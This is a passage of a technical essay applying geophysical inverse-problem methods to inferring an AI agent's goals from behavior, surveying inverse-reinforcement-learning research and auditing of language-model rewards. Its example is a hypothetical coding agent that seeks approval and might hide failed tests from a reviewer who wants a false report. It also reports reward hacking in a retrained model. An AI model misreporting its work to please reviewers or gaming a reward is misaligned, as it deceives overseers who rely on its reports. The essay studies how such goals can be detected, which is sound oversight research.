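If the record determined every weight, *R* would be the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The last row matches the identity matrix, so the estimate of the completion weight is correct. The first two rows are identical, and the estimates of *h* and *a* both equal half of *h* + *a*, whether the agent is purely honest, purely approval-seeking or anything in between. Without the matrix, an investigator who computed *h* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.5 might conclude that the agent cares equally about honesty and approval.

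The resolution matrix does not depend on the measurement results, so an investigator can compute it before the agent runs and find that runs of this kind will never separate honesty from approval.

The resolution matrix depends on the choice of generalized inverse. Another investigator might attribute all truthful reporting to honesty and always estimate *a* = 0. The first row of the matrix would then be (1, 1, 0), so the supposed estimate of honesty would be the sum of both weights. The two investigators report different goals even though they have measured the same thing.

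### Questions with a definite answer

*Linear inference problems with deterministic constraints* (Al-Attar, 2021) distinguishes inverse problems, which aim to recover the whole unknown, from inference problems, which aim to recover only a few of its numerical properties. In that paper, error-free data determine a property if and only if every change in the null space of the data leaves the property unchanged. For the coding agent, the data determine a property only if moving along (1, −1, 0) does not change it.

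| Property of the goal | Formula | Change after one step along (1, −1, 0) | Does the record determine it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a truthful, approved report | *h* + *a* | 0 | yes |
| Reward for completing a task | *c* | 0 | yes |
| Whether such a report is worth more than a completed task | *h* + *a* − *c* | 0 | yes |
| Weight of honesty | *h* | 1 | no |
| Preference for the truth when the reviewer wants a false report | *h* − *a* | 2 | no |

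The third property is a comparison between motives, which an investigator can make even though one side remains a mixture. The last property matters most when the agent moves to the team with the release date.

When a property fails this test, the data usually do not narrow down its value at all. Al-Attar shows that unless some combination of the properties of interest is also a combination of the measurements, the data are compatible with every possible value of those properties. He illustrates this with a function on a sphere, measured at 250 points that are all in the oceans. The aim is to find the strength of a particular global pattern of highs and lows. Any strength fits the data, because the function can take any shape between the points. Similarly, *h* could be 0, 1 or −500, with *a* adjusted to compensate. An investigator can exclude any of these values only by adding a constraint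 from outside the record.

Al-Attar also warns that a property chosen without regard to the data will almost surely fail the test. A random combination of *h*, *a* and *c* has no chance of giving *h* and *a* exactly equal weight, just as a random line through the origin has no chance of lying exactly in a given plane. An investigator who starts with a question about an agent's motives should therefore expect that an ordinary behavioral record will not answer it, unless someone collected the record with that question in mind.

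### Nearly indistinguishable goals

A record can also distinguish two goals in principle but not in practice. Suppose the agent works with two reviewers who never approve false reports. The first approves every truthful report, and the second approves 90% of them. If we leave out task completion, the two measurements are *h* + *a* and *h* + 0.9*a*, so the rows of *G* are (1, 1) and (1, 0.9). This matrix is invertible, its null space contains only the zero vector, and its resolution matrix is the identity, so with perfect data the investigator would learn both weights exactly.

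The singular values are about 1.95 and 0.051. The larger corresponds to a direction close to (1, 1), in which both weights grow, and the smaller to a direction close to (1, −1), in which one weight grows as the other shrinks. Calculating the weights can magnify a measurement error about twenty times, because it involves dividing by 0.051. For example, if the true weights are *h* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.3, perfect measurements would be 1 and 0.97. Errors of 0.03 in opposite directions could change these to 1.03 and 0.94, which would give *h* = 0.13 and *a* = 0.9. An agent that cares mostly about honesty would then appear to care mostly about approval, although the calculated total reward for an approved truthful report would be off by only 3%.

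The compromise between sharpness and error appears here too. An investigator can combine the measurements into an average of the two weights, and try to make it as close to pure honesty as possible:

| Share of honesty in the average | Multipliers for the two measurements | Error of the average, if each measurement has an error of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.31 and 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 60% | −1.4 and 2 | 2.4 |
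| 75% | −4.25 and 5 | 6.6 |
| 100% | −9 and 10 | 13.5 |

Geophysicists have to separate confounded quantities in a similar way. The frequencies of the Earth's vibrations depend on its density and on the speeds of two kinds of seismic wave. To isolate density, Masters and Gubbins (2003) looked for a weighted combination of the frequencies whose sensitivity to density is concentrated at a chosen depth and whose sensitivity to the wave speeds is as close to zero as possible.

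With β = 5, the investigator needs about 600 runs with the first reviewer to measure *h* + *a* with a standard error of 0.1 points, but roughly 100,000 runs with each reviewer to measure *h* alone with the same precision. Saying only that the record identifies the goal would therefore be misleading.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in sequential decisions. Earlier researchers had shown that watching an agent in two environments can determine its reward up to a constant if the transition probabilities satisfy a rank condition, a yes-or-no test like checking whether *G* has a null space. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour constructed a pair of two-state environments that passes this test. The agent receives a reward of 1 in the second state, but its actions have no effect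 on where it goes next in one environment and only a very small effect in the other, so it has almost no reason to prefer one action to another. The opposite reward, a penalty for being in the second state, therefore fits its behavior perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the other. A policy based on this reversed reward performs very poorly in a third environment, where actions do matter.

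Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose measuring the angle between the set of changes that one environment leaves undetected and the set that the other leaves undetected, instead of applying the yes-or-no test. In the coding example, these sets are lines along (1, −1) and (0.9, −1), which cross at about 3 degrees. Measurement errors turn the lines into bands, and bands that cross at such a small angle overlap in a long, thin region containing very different goals. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove an upper limit on the loss from using the inferred reward in a new environment. The limit is inversely proportional to the squared sine of half the angle, so halving a small angle makes the limit about four times as large.

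They also tested the idea in a simulated grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent off course, north in one environment and east in the other. Stronger wind made the two environments more different and increased the angle. With the same number of demonstrations, the inferred rewards were then closer to the true one and worked better in new environments.

### Ambiguity that does not matter

Most questions about a goal are not linear formulas. Someone may want to know which policy is best under it, or whether the agent will ever make a false report. Skalse and colleagues give a general version of the test that also covers these cases. Let *f* be the rule that takes a reward function to the data it would produce, and let *g* be the rule that takes it to the answer someone wants. The data are sufficient if, for every pair of reward functions *R*₁ and *R*₂,

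*f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) implies *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂)

The data determine the answer to a question about the reward if all rewards that agree on the data also agree on the answer. Skalse and colleagues write this condition as *f* ≤ *g*, where *f* maps a reward to the data and *g* maps it to the answer, and say that *g* tolerates the ambiguity of *f*. When *f* and *g* are both linear, this is Al-Attar's condition on null spaces.

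An inferred reward is often used to compute an optimal policy for the same environment. If the data determine the agent's Boltzmann-rational policy, the rewards consistent with that policy differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, neither of which affects which actions are best. An engineer who wants a policy without the agent's mistakes can therefore use any of these rewards. In the environment with three states and two actions, 15 of the reward function's 18 dimensions remained free, but this freedom doesn't affect the optimal policy.

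Skalse and colleagues find that for most of the data sources they study, the ambiguity about the goal does not change which policies are optimal in a fixed environment. An important exception is a set of error-free comparisons between pairs of outcomes, which reveals only their order. Suppose we know that a coding agent ranks a finished project above an unfinished one, and an unfinished one above a broken one. It can leave the project unfinished or try a rewrite that has an even chance of finishing or breaking it. The best choice depends on how much better or worse the outcomes are, which we cannot determine from their order.

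This favorable result has limited value for someone worried about an agent's goals. It assumes that the behavior was recorded in the same environment the question is about, but investigators usually want to predict behavior in a different one.

### Behavior in a changed environment

Skalse and colleagues prove that recorded behavior places no limits on the expected rewards of actions whose transition probabilities differ in a new environment. For any expected rewards chosen for those actions, some reward function produces them in the new environment and differs from the agent's true reward function only by an S′-redistribution in the recorded one. An S′-redistribution changes how reward depends on the next state but preserves each action's expected reward, so this reward function fits the recorded behavior exactly as well as the true one.

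The construction is easy to follow for a single action. Suppose the recorded reviewer approves 80% of truthful reports, and an approved truthful report earns *x* points and a rejected one *y* points. The record fixes only the expected reward, say at 1 point:

0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 1

A new reviewer approves 60% of truthful reports. If we want a truthful report to be worth −5 points on average with this reviewer, we need a second equation:

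0.6*x* + 0.4*y* = −5

The solution is *x* = 7 and *y* = −23. If the target is 10 points instead, the solution is *x* = −8 and *y* = 37. Both rewards fit the record perfectly, but an agent with the first would avoid truthful reports under the new reviewer if false ones earned nothing. Every target has a solution because it gives two independent equations in two unknowns. According to Skalse and colleagues, the problem affects any data that can be computed from a Q-function, including the policies of all three standard behavioral models.

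The theorem assumes that rewards may depend on the next state. If they cannot, S′-redistribution has no effect and the construction fails, although potential shaping still leaves some ambiguity. The assumption is hard to avoid for the coding agent, because approval comes only after the report.

The goal given by *x* = 7 and *y* = −23 may seem peculiar, and the theorem proves only that such a reward exists, not that any real agent is likely to have it. The rewards also become more extreme as the environments become more alike. For example, if the new reviewer approved 79% of truthful reports, making a report worth −5 points would require *x* = 121 and *y* = −479. An investigator who could rule out such large numbers would regain some ability to predict behavior after small changes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove such a guarantee for bounded rewards that depend on the state and action.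 A reward inferred in one environment works approximately in another if the two are similar enough, and the possible loss grows with the range of allowed rewards.

Limits on the size of rewards help much less when the new environment contains steps that never occurred in the record. The original reviewer never disapproved of a truthful report, so the record is consistent with any reward for that outcome. The reward is 1 point under the honesty goal and 0 points under the approval goal, and a reasonable limit would allow both.

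### Limits of the comparison with geophysics

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) analyze a problem related to the three-weight linear illustration. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and ask how sensitive the agent's policy is to changing the weights in each direction. If a direction has zero sensitivity in an environment, no number of demonstrations there can reveal the reward along it. They prove that when a new environment depends on directions that none of the observed environments reveals, part of the possible loss does not shrink as demonstrations accumulate.

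Their analysis has to deal with a nonlinear forward map: the same change in the coding agent's goal can change its choices by different amounts, depending on the starting goal. With β = 5, measuring its total reward for a truthful report with a standard error of 0.1 points takes about 600 runs if the total is 1 point, but 88,000 if it is 2 points, because false reports are then much rarer. How precisely the investigator can measure the goal therefore depends on the goal itself. In the setting that Villin and colleagues study, at least the null space is the same whatever the true weights are.

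The problem is worse for an optimal agent, because small changes to the weights usually don't change its behavior at all. An analysis of small changes would therefore find no sensitivity in any direction, even though the behavior rules out half of the possible weights.

Geophysicists often treat nonlinear problems as linear by making small corrections to a reasonable starting model of the Earth. According to the UCSD notes, this can miss models that fit the data but lie far from the starting point. The notes add that, for most of the Earth's vibrations, the approximation works for changes of up to several percent, which is about the uncertainty in models of the average Earth at each depth. Goal inference seldom has such a good starting point. The honesty goal differs from the approval goal by more than a small correction, and an investigator may have no reason to start closer to one than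 to the other.

Local averages are also harder to interpret for goals than for the Earth's interior. Depths have a natural order, so the average density between 600 and 700 km is a meaningful, if blurred, description of that part of the Earth. Honesty and approval have no such order, so the average of their weights doesn't describe a single motive, even approximately, although the record determines it.

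The most serious difference is that geophysicists know what their unknowns are, since the Earth has a density at every depth, whereas nobody has an equivalent list of the possible components of an AI system's goal. If the list is incomplete, the resolution matrix can be misleading. Suppose the investigator had considered only honesty and task completion. The two measurements would then be *h* and *c*, and the resolution matrix would be the identity, which would appear to show that the record determines the whole goal. With approval on the list, the entries for honesty and approval are ½. They fall to ⅓ if the investigator adds a fourth component that the agent satisfied in the same runs, such as a preference for reports that match the test log.

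Al-Attar makes the same criticism of geophysical studies that allow too small a range of models. These studies may find models that fit, but they inevitably understate the uncertainty, usually by an amount no one can calculate. Villin and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming the features are known. In their experiments, every state and action of a small simulated environment has its own weight. For larger problems, they suggest using the last hidden layer of a neural network as a set of learned features, but none of these features has to correspond to anything a person would recognize as honesty or a desire for approval.

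## How much of the answer comes from prior assumptions?

Methods for inferring goals usually return a single reward function, even when the recorded behavior leaves part of the goal undetermined. The missing part has to come from an assumption. Suppose an investigator measures the coding agent's reward for a truthful, approved report as 2 points, so the weights on honesty (*h*) and approval (*a*) satisfy *h* + *a* = 2. The (*h*, *a*) pairs (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (−5, 7) all fit. A method that picks one does so through a preference that somebody built into it, and its users may not know what that preference is.

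### Regularization

The standard remedy for an ill-posed problem is regularization, which adds a preference about the solution to the requirement that it fit the data. The best-known form, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, prefers small solutions. For the coding agent, it minimizes

(*h* + *a* − 2)² + λ(*h*² + *a*²)

The first term penalizes a poor fit, the second penalizes large weights, and λ sets the balance between them. The minimum is at *h* = *a* = 2/(2 + λ), so (*h*, *a*) approaches (1, 1) as λ approaches zero. The weights are equal because the penalty has the same form for both. If we replace the penalty with λ(*h*²/4 + *a*²), which penalizes the honesty weight less, (*h*, *a*) approaches (1.6, 0.4) instead, and the fit is just as good.

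Regularization also makes the answer less sensitive to measurement error. In the earlier example with a second reviewer whose approval counted for 99% of the usual amount, a one percent error changed the answer from pure honesty to pure approval. With λ = 0.01, the same error changes the weights only from (0.502, 0.497) to (0.497, 0.498). But the measurements without and with the error are exactly what a purely honest agent and a purely approval-seeking one would produce, respectively, so the method now gives almost the same answer for both agents.

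### Margins and entropy

Maximum-margin IRL selects rewards under which the observed behavior outscores its alternatives by a wide margin. Multiplying all the weights by ten would multiply the margin by ten, so the method has to limit the size of the weights. For the coding agent, the margin between a truthful and a false report is *h* + *a*. If we measure size by the sum of squares, the smallest weights that achieve a margin of 2 are again (1, 1).

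Ng and Russell's original algorithm measured a reward function's size by the sum of its absolute values. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this encourages a reward function that is zero in most states. In our example, it does not pick out one answer, because every mixture from (2, 0) to (0, 2) has the same total size. If explaining the behavior by honesty alone or by approval alone gave even a slightly smaller total than the other, the method would choose that explanation and give the other goal no weight.

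Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that requiring a margin causes trouble when the behavior is imperfect, because there may be no reward function that makes the behavior both optimal and much better than the alternatives. Their method averages certain features of the observed behavior, such as the miles of highway in a driver's route. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce those averages, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond those averages. Under this distribution, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

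The entropy principle determines which distribution over behavior to use, but not necessarily which reward. If 88.1% of the coding agent's reports are truthful, the formula (with β = 1) implies only that *h* + *a* = 2. A computer would normally search for the weights by starting from initial values and improving the fit in small steps. Each step changes both weights by the same amount, because honesty and approval always occur together in the record. The starting point therefore acts as a preference, even if nobody intended it as one. A search that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and one that starts at (1, 0) ends at (1.5, 0.5).

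Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, describing each route by 22 features. On trips held out for testing, the predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 75.3% for a maximum-margin method. This is good evidence that the method predicts routes better than the maximum-margin method, but weaker evidence about what the drivers valued, since weights that differ only along the null space would predict the same routes.

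### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Bayesian methods state the preference openly, as a prior probability for each reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a typical IRL problem contains too little information for a single answer. They describe an agent that keeps returning to one state, from which it moves on at random to one of three. The agent may value the state it returns to, or it may go there for the chance of reaching one of the others. Their method gives a probability to every candidate:

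P(*R* | record) ∝ P(record | *R*) × P(*R*)

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, the probability of the recorded actions under reward *R* in the Boltzmann-rational model. The second is the prior. Multiplying them and rescaling gives the posterior. If two rewards make the recorded actions equally probable, the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities.

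Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different problems. A uniform prior suits an investigator who knows only the range of possible rewards. A Gaussian or Laplacian prior, which favors rewards near zero, suits problems where most states have little or no reward. For adventure games, they use a prior under which similar situations tend to have similar rewards. They also prove that when the observed policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm gives the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extends this result to several other methods, matching maximum-margin planning to a Gaussian prior and maximum-entropy IRL to a uniform one.

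Choi and Kim's experiments show how much the prior can contribute. They simulated an agent on a grid whose rewards depended on 36 weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution. With a uniform prior, their method's estimate was 4.45 away from the true weights. With the Gaussian prior that had generated the weights, the distance fell to 0.83. Ignoring the agent's behavior and guessing zero for every weight would have given a distance of about 1.9. Yet the policies computed from the method's two estimates were about equally good, falling short of the best possible value by 0.13 and 0.16.

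An investigator who wants one reward function must also decide how to summarize the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir favor the mean, because the posterior often has several peaks and the highest may not be representative. Choi and Kim prefer the highest peak. In their five-state example, the prior is centered on the true reward, yet the optimal action under the posterior mean differs from the observed action in one state. This can happen because the mean averages over all rewards, including many that do not fit the behavior.

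### What the prior does to the coding agent

Suppose the investigator gives honesty and approval independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variances *v*ₕ and *v*ₐ. A larger variance means that the investigator considers large weights, positive or negative, more plausible for that motive. If the record then shows exactly that *h* + *a* = 2, the posterior means are

*h* = 2*v*ₕ/(*v*ₕ + *v*ₐ) and *a* = 2*v*ₐ/(*v*ₕ + *v*ₐ)

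Tikhonov regularization approaches these answers as λ goes to zero, because a Gaussian prior amounts to a penalty on squared weights. In the posterior, the difference *h* − *a* has variance 4*v*ₕ*v*ₐ/(*v*ₕ + *v*ₐ). This difference matters because the agent reports truthfully to the reviewer with the release date only if *h* is greater than *a*.

| Prior variances (honesty, approval) | Posterior mean (*h*, *a*) | *h* + *a* | *h* − *a*, with standard deviation | Probability of a truthful report to the new reviewer |
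|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 ± 1.41 | 50% |
| 4 and 1 | (1.6, 0.4) | 2 | 1.2 ± 1.79 | 75% |
| 1 and 4 | (0.4, 1.6) | 2 | −1.2 ± 1.79 | 25% |
| 1 and 0.0001 | (2.00, 0.00) | 2 | 2.00 ± 0.02 | over 99.9% |

With equal variances, the sum and the difference are independent, so the investigator learns nothing about the difference by measuring the sum. The variance of the difference stays at 2 even after a million runs.

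With variances of 4 and 1, the record seems informative, because the probability of a truthful report to the new reviewer rises from 50% under the prior to 75%. The investigator assumed that honesty weights are usually larger in size than approval weights, and so attributes most of a positive sum to honesty. This reasoning is sound if the assumption is right, but nothing in the record tests it. An investigator who swapped the variances would conclude from the same runs that the agent will probably lie.

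### Whether to use a prior at all

Geophysicists have long disagreed about how much to rely on prior assumptions. Zaroli quotes Albert Tarantola, who described two philosophies in 2006. In the first, which includes the Backus–Gilbert approach, investigators avoid prior information about the unknowns because it could bias their conclusions. In the second, which is Bayesian, they use new data to update what they already believed. For the coding agent, a follower of Backus and Gilbert would report that *h* + *a* is 2 and decline to estimate *h* − *a*, whereas a Bayesian would give a probability distribution for both.

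One argument for using priors is that investigators often know something relevant, and it is wasteful to ignore it. Tarantola and Valette (1982), in *Inverse problems = Quest for information*, wanted a method that could include any kind of prior information and also errors in the theory that connects the unknowns to the data. Mosegaard and Tarantola (2000), in *Probabilistic Approach to Inverse Problems*, count prior information among the fundamental elements of any inverse problem. Zaroli, who works in the Backus–Gilbert tradition, concedes that the approach cannot use known extreme values or correlations. Another argument is practical, since a team that has to decide today whether to move the agent to the new reviewer can't act on a refusal to answer, and whatever it decides will reflect some belief about *h* − *a*.

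The case against using a prior distribution is that the available information is often much weaker than a probability distribution. Zaroli thinks that most seismic studies of the Earth's interior have no relevant prior information and use ad hoc constraints instead. *Constraints versus Priors* gives the example of an X-ray specimen, which must absorb between 0 and 100% of the incident energy. A frequentist method (one that assigns no probabilities to the unknown itself) can use this range alone. A Bayesian method also needs a probability distribution over the range, and adding one can substantially change both the estimate and its apparent uncertainty.

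A uniform distribution can be a strong assumption. Suppose we know that neither of the agent's weights is negative. This constraint alone puts *h* between 0 and 2. If we also treat all the allowed pairs as equally probable, there is a 50% chance that honesty accounts for more than half of the total. Now suppose we list ten motives that always occurred together in the record, again with non-negative weights that add up to 2, and treat all the allowed combinations as equally probable. The chance that honesty accounts for more than half falls to 1 in 512, although we have only made the list longer and observed nothing new about the agent.

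Another danger, shown in the last row of the earlier table, is that a confident prior can produce a precise estimate of a difference that the record does not determine. That investigator was almost sure from the start that the agent had no approval motive. The course notes *Bayesian and Frequentist Estimation and Inference* make the general point that a suitable prior can make the formal Bayesian uncertainty as small as desired.

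I don't expect this dispute to be settled in general, and Zaroli doubts that either side is always right. But a Bayesian can repeat the calculation with several very different priors and see which conclusions stay the same. In the table, *h* + *a* stays at 2 throughout, while the prediction for the new reviewer ranges from 25% to almost 100%. With error-free data, a property comes out the same under every prior that rules nothing out exactly when the data determine it, so both schools would agree on such properties. The check seems especially worthwhile for goals, because nobody has a catalog of AI systems with known goals from which to work out how common each goal is.

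### Recovering rewards from language models

Researchers have applied these methods to language models whose training reward they knew. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. The reward came from a toxicity classifier. They then tried to recover it with a maximum-margin method, by comparing the trained models' text with toxic text from the models before training. The recovered rewards classified held-out sentences as toxic or non-toxic with an accuracy of 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. (The paper's abstract gives the figure as "up to 85%".)

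They also used the recovered rewards to train the original models again. On one standard set of prompts, the smaller model's rate of toxic output was 12.4% before this training, 6.7% after training with the classifier and 6.2% after training with the recovered reward. The larger model's rate barely changed, from 23.7% to 22.2% with the classifier and 22.3% with the recovered reward.

The fitting procedure ran for 60 rounds on the smaller model and produced a slightly different reward function each round. Eight of these functions classified text about equally well but assigned quite different rewards, some mainly penalizing toxic sentences and others mainly rewarding non-toxic ones. Some of the functions may differ by little more than a constant, which would be harmless.

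Joselowitz and colleagues regard the ambiguity as a strength, since a developer can choose whichever reward suits the task. This makes sense for training a new model but is less helpful for identifying an existing model's goals, because the developer's choice isn't evidence of what those goals are.

Most of the same researchers then developed a Bayesian version in *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025). They again started from models trained against a toxicity classifier, using six from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families with between 70 million and about 1 billion parameters. For each prompt, they collected one completion from the trained model and one from the model before training.

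Their candidate rewards are linear. A fixed part of the language model turns each completion *o* into a list of numbers φ(*o*), its features, and the reward is a weighted sum θ · φ(*o*). The features stay frozen, so only the weights θ are unknown. The likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

P(trained model's completion is better) = 1/(1 + exp(−αθ · Δφ))

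Δφ is the difference between the two completions' features, and α is a fixed constant that sets how decisive the comparisons are. The prior on the weights is Gaussian, with mean zero and the same variance for every feature, as in the first row of the coding agent's table. Because the exact posterior has no simple formula, Bou and colleagues approximate it with a mean-field Gaussian, which gives each weight its own mean and variance and treats the weights as independent.

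Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. After each round they computed the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which measures the volume of the region where the weights probably lie. For the Llama model, the log-determinant fell in every round, and the recovered reward also became more accurate and better calibrated. They call this shrinking of the region posterior contraction, and take it as direct evidence that non-identifiability is decreasing.

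Another test checked whether the method identifies text for which its reward estimates should be uncertain. The variance of a completion's reward had a correlation of 0.989 with its distance from the training data. This follows partly from the formulas. In a linear model with a mean-field posterior, the variance of the reward is the sum of each squared feature times the variance of its weight, so it tends to be large for any text with extreme features. The correlation shows that the method flags unusual text, but not that it would flag ordinary-looking text on which two well-fitting goals disagree.

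Finally, they trained the original Llama model with the recovered rewards. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. The model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from rounds two to five, it wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as when it was trained with the original classifier. The version that Bou and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026 adds an experiment on preferences for helpful answers.

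This last test is harder to pass than the fit check, because training pushes a model toward whatever the reward overvalues, including text unlike anything in the record. But a wrong reward can still pass. If we retrained the coding agent with its original reviewer, it would write truthful reports under any of the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2).

### Contraction without identification

Whether a shrinking posterior shows that the goal is becoming identified depends on which directions shrink. We can check this in the coding example, where we know that the record never separates honesty from approval. Give both weights independent priors with variance 1, and let the investigator measure their sum *n* times, each time with an independent error of variance 0.1. The exact posterior then has these properties:

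- The log-determinant of the covariance matrix is −log(1 + 20*n*), which falls without limit.
- The variance of *h* + *a* is 2/(1 + 20*n*), which goes to zero.
- The variance of *h* − *a* is 2, whatever *n* is.
- The variance of each weight is (1 + 10*n*)/(1 + 20*n*), which never falls below ½.

The posterior is a ridge along the line *h* + *a* = 2. More data make the ridge thinner but not shorter, so its area still goes to zero. The log-determinant depends only on that area. When it falls, the data are determining something about the goal, but that may not be what the investigator wants to know.

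The mean-field approximation makes matters worse, since a distribution without correlations can't represent a slanting ridge. The usual fitting procedure heavily penalizes placing probability where the exact posterior has almost none, so it produces a small circle that fits inside the ridge. The variance of each weight becomes 1/(1 + 10*n*), the same as if the investigator already knew the other weight. Splitting the data into rounds and passing the posterior from each round to the next gives the same variances.

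| Measurements of *h* + *a* | Log-determinant (exact) | Variance of *h* (exact) | Variance of *h* (mean-field) | Variance of *h* − *a* (exact) | Variance of *h* − *a* (mean-field) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −3.0 | 0.52 | 0.091 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 10 | −5.3 | 0.50 | 0.0099 | 2 | 0.020 |
| 100 | −7.6 | 0.50 | 0.0010 | 2 | 0.0020 |

After 100 measurements, an investigator using the mean-field posterior would estimate *h* − *a* as 0, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the agent is purely honest, the true difference is 2, about 45 standard deviations away. The investigator would be just as confident about the new reviewer, for whom only this difference matters, as about the original one.

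These figures are calculated from the formulas for an example built to be confounded, and do not describe the data in *The Alignment Auditor*. The Bradley–Terry likelihood would give different numbers, although in this example it too depends only on *h* + *a*. How far the problem affects the published results depends on how strongly the features of real completions are correlated. *The Alignment Auditor* puts each feature on a common scale, which does not remove these correlations. The log-determinant it tracks is computed from the mean-field variances, so it would fall whether or not such a ridge existed.

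Bou and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Linear rewards on frozen features may be too simple for complex behavior, and poor features can hide the structure of the task and make the reward harder to identify. Their models were small or medium-sized, and their ground truth was a classifier standing in for human judgment. As a possible improvement, they suggest a prior under which only a few features matter. Such a prior would favor pure honesty and pure approval over mixtures of the two, but would not favor either one over the other.

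A more direct remedy is to keep the correlations. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method for sampling from the posterior without assuming its shape, and it scales better than Ramachandran and Amir's original sampler. For the coding agent, the samples would spread along the whole ridge, showing how little the investigator knows about *h* − *a*. The investigator would need evidence about honesty alone or approval alone to shorten the ridge.

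## What if we do not know how well the system pursues its goal?

A photograph may look blurred because the camera was out of focus or because it shows fog. Someone who knows exactly how the lens blurs can work back to a sharper picture. Without that knowledge, we can always explain the photograph perfectly, but uselessly, by assuming that the lens was flawless and the scene looked just like the picture.

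Goal inference has the same difficulty when we no longer assume we know the behavioral model. We inferred *h* + *a* = 1 from the coding agent's record only because we assumed β = 5. A noisier agent with β = 1 and a total reward of 5 points fits the record equally well. So does an agent with β = −5 and a total of −1, which dislikes truthful, approved reports and almost always picks the option it likes less. The record doesn't rule out this last agent, though few people would take it seriously.

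### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, which specifies what the agent would do in every state. It includes the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs. The paper is about people, whose preferences a machine might try to infer, but the mathematics applies to any agent. It assumes that the investigator knows the complete policy, so there is no shortage of data. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if applying the planner to the reward function produces that policy.

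"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is. So even if we knew everything an agent would do, we couldn't rule out any goal without also knowing something about its planner.

New environments can reduce the ambiguity that remains under a known behavioral model, but they may not help when the planner is unknown. Suppose the coding agent also reports failures truthfully to the reviewer with the release date. Under the simple forward map, this would show that the agent gives honesty more weight than approval. If the planner is unknown, the agent might instead care only about approval and report truthfully because it hasn't noticed that this reviewer wants a false report.

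Three compatible pairs exist for any policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | It is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does |
| Produces the same policy for every reward | 0 for everything | It has no goal |
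| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | It wants to do anything else and fails every time |

The trick in the last row also works on sensible explanations. If a competent planner with the goal of honesty fits the behavior, so does the reversed planner with the goal of dishonesty.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when theories make identical predictions, we can use any of them to predict. All compatible pairs predict the same behavior from the agent as it is now, but their predictions differ when somebody changes the planner. If developers make the coding agent better at reading its reviewers, an honest agent will keep reporting failures, while the unobservant approval-seeker will start to hide them from the reviewer who has the release date. The choice of pair also matters to anyone who acts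 on the inferred goal, as a machine assistant would. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

The usual way around such results is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. The degenerate pairs might seem to score badly on this measure, since rewarding everything the agent does would seemingly require a very long list.

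The degenerate pairs are all close to the minimum complexity for a planner and reward compatible with the policy. Running the planner on the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A program for the policy needs only a few extra lines, such as "give 1 point if the action is the one the policy would take", to become a program for a degenerate pair. Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, one in the planner and one in the reward, so a goal and its opposite are about equally simple.

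Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the pair people would call reasonable is more complex than these. A reasonable account of a person has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what is rational, and sometimes change their own minds. If the policy does not settle these questions, the answers are extra information, and a preference for simplicity counts against any pair that includes them.

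The argument depends on the programming language, since a language could be invented that gives the reasonable pair a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a language that expresses the basic operations briefly. They also treat pairs as equally simple if their lengths differ by less than some constant, whose size they leave to judgment. This is a weak point, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit, so 20 bits make a difference of about a million to one. If a language has a short command for maximizing and needs 20 more bits for minimizing, the prior strongly favors the sensible goal over its reverse. Under a language with the opposite convention, the prior favors the reverse just as strongly, and the agent's behavior gives us no reason to choose one language over the other.

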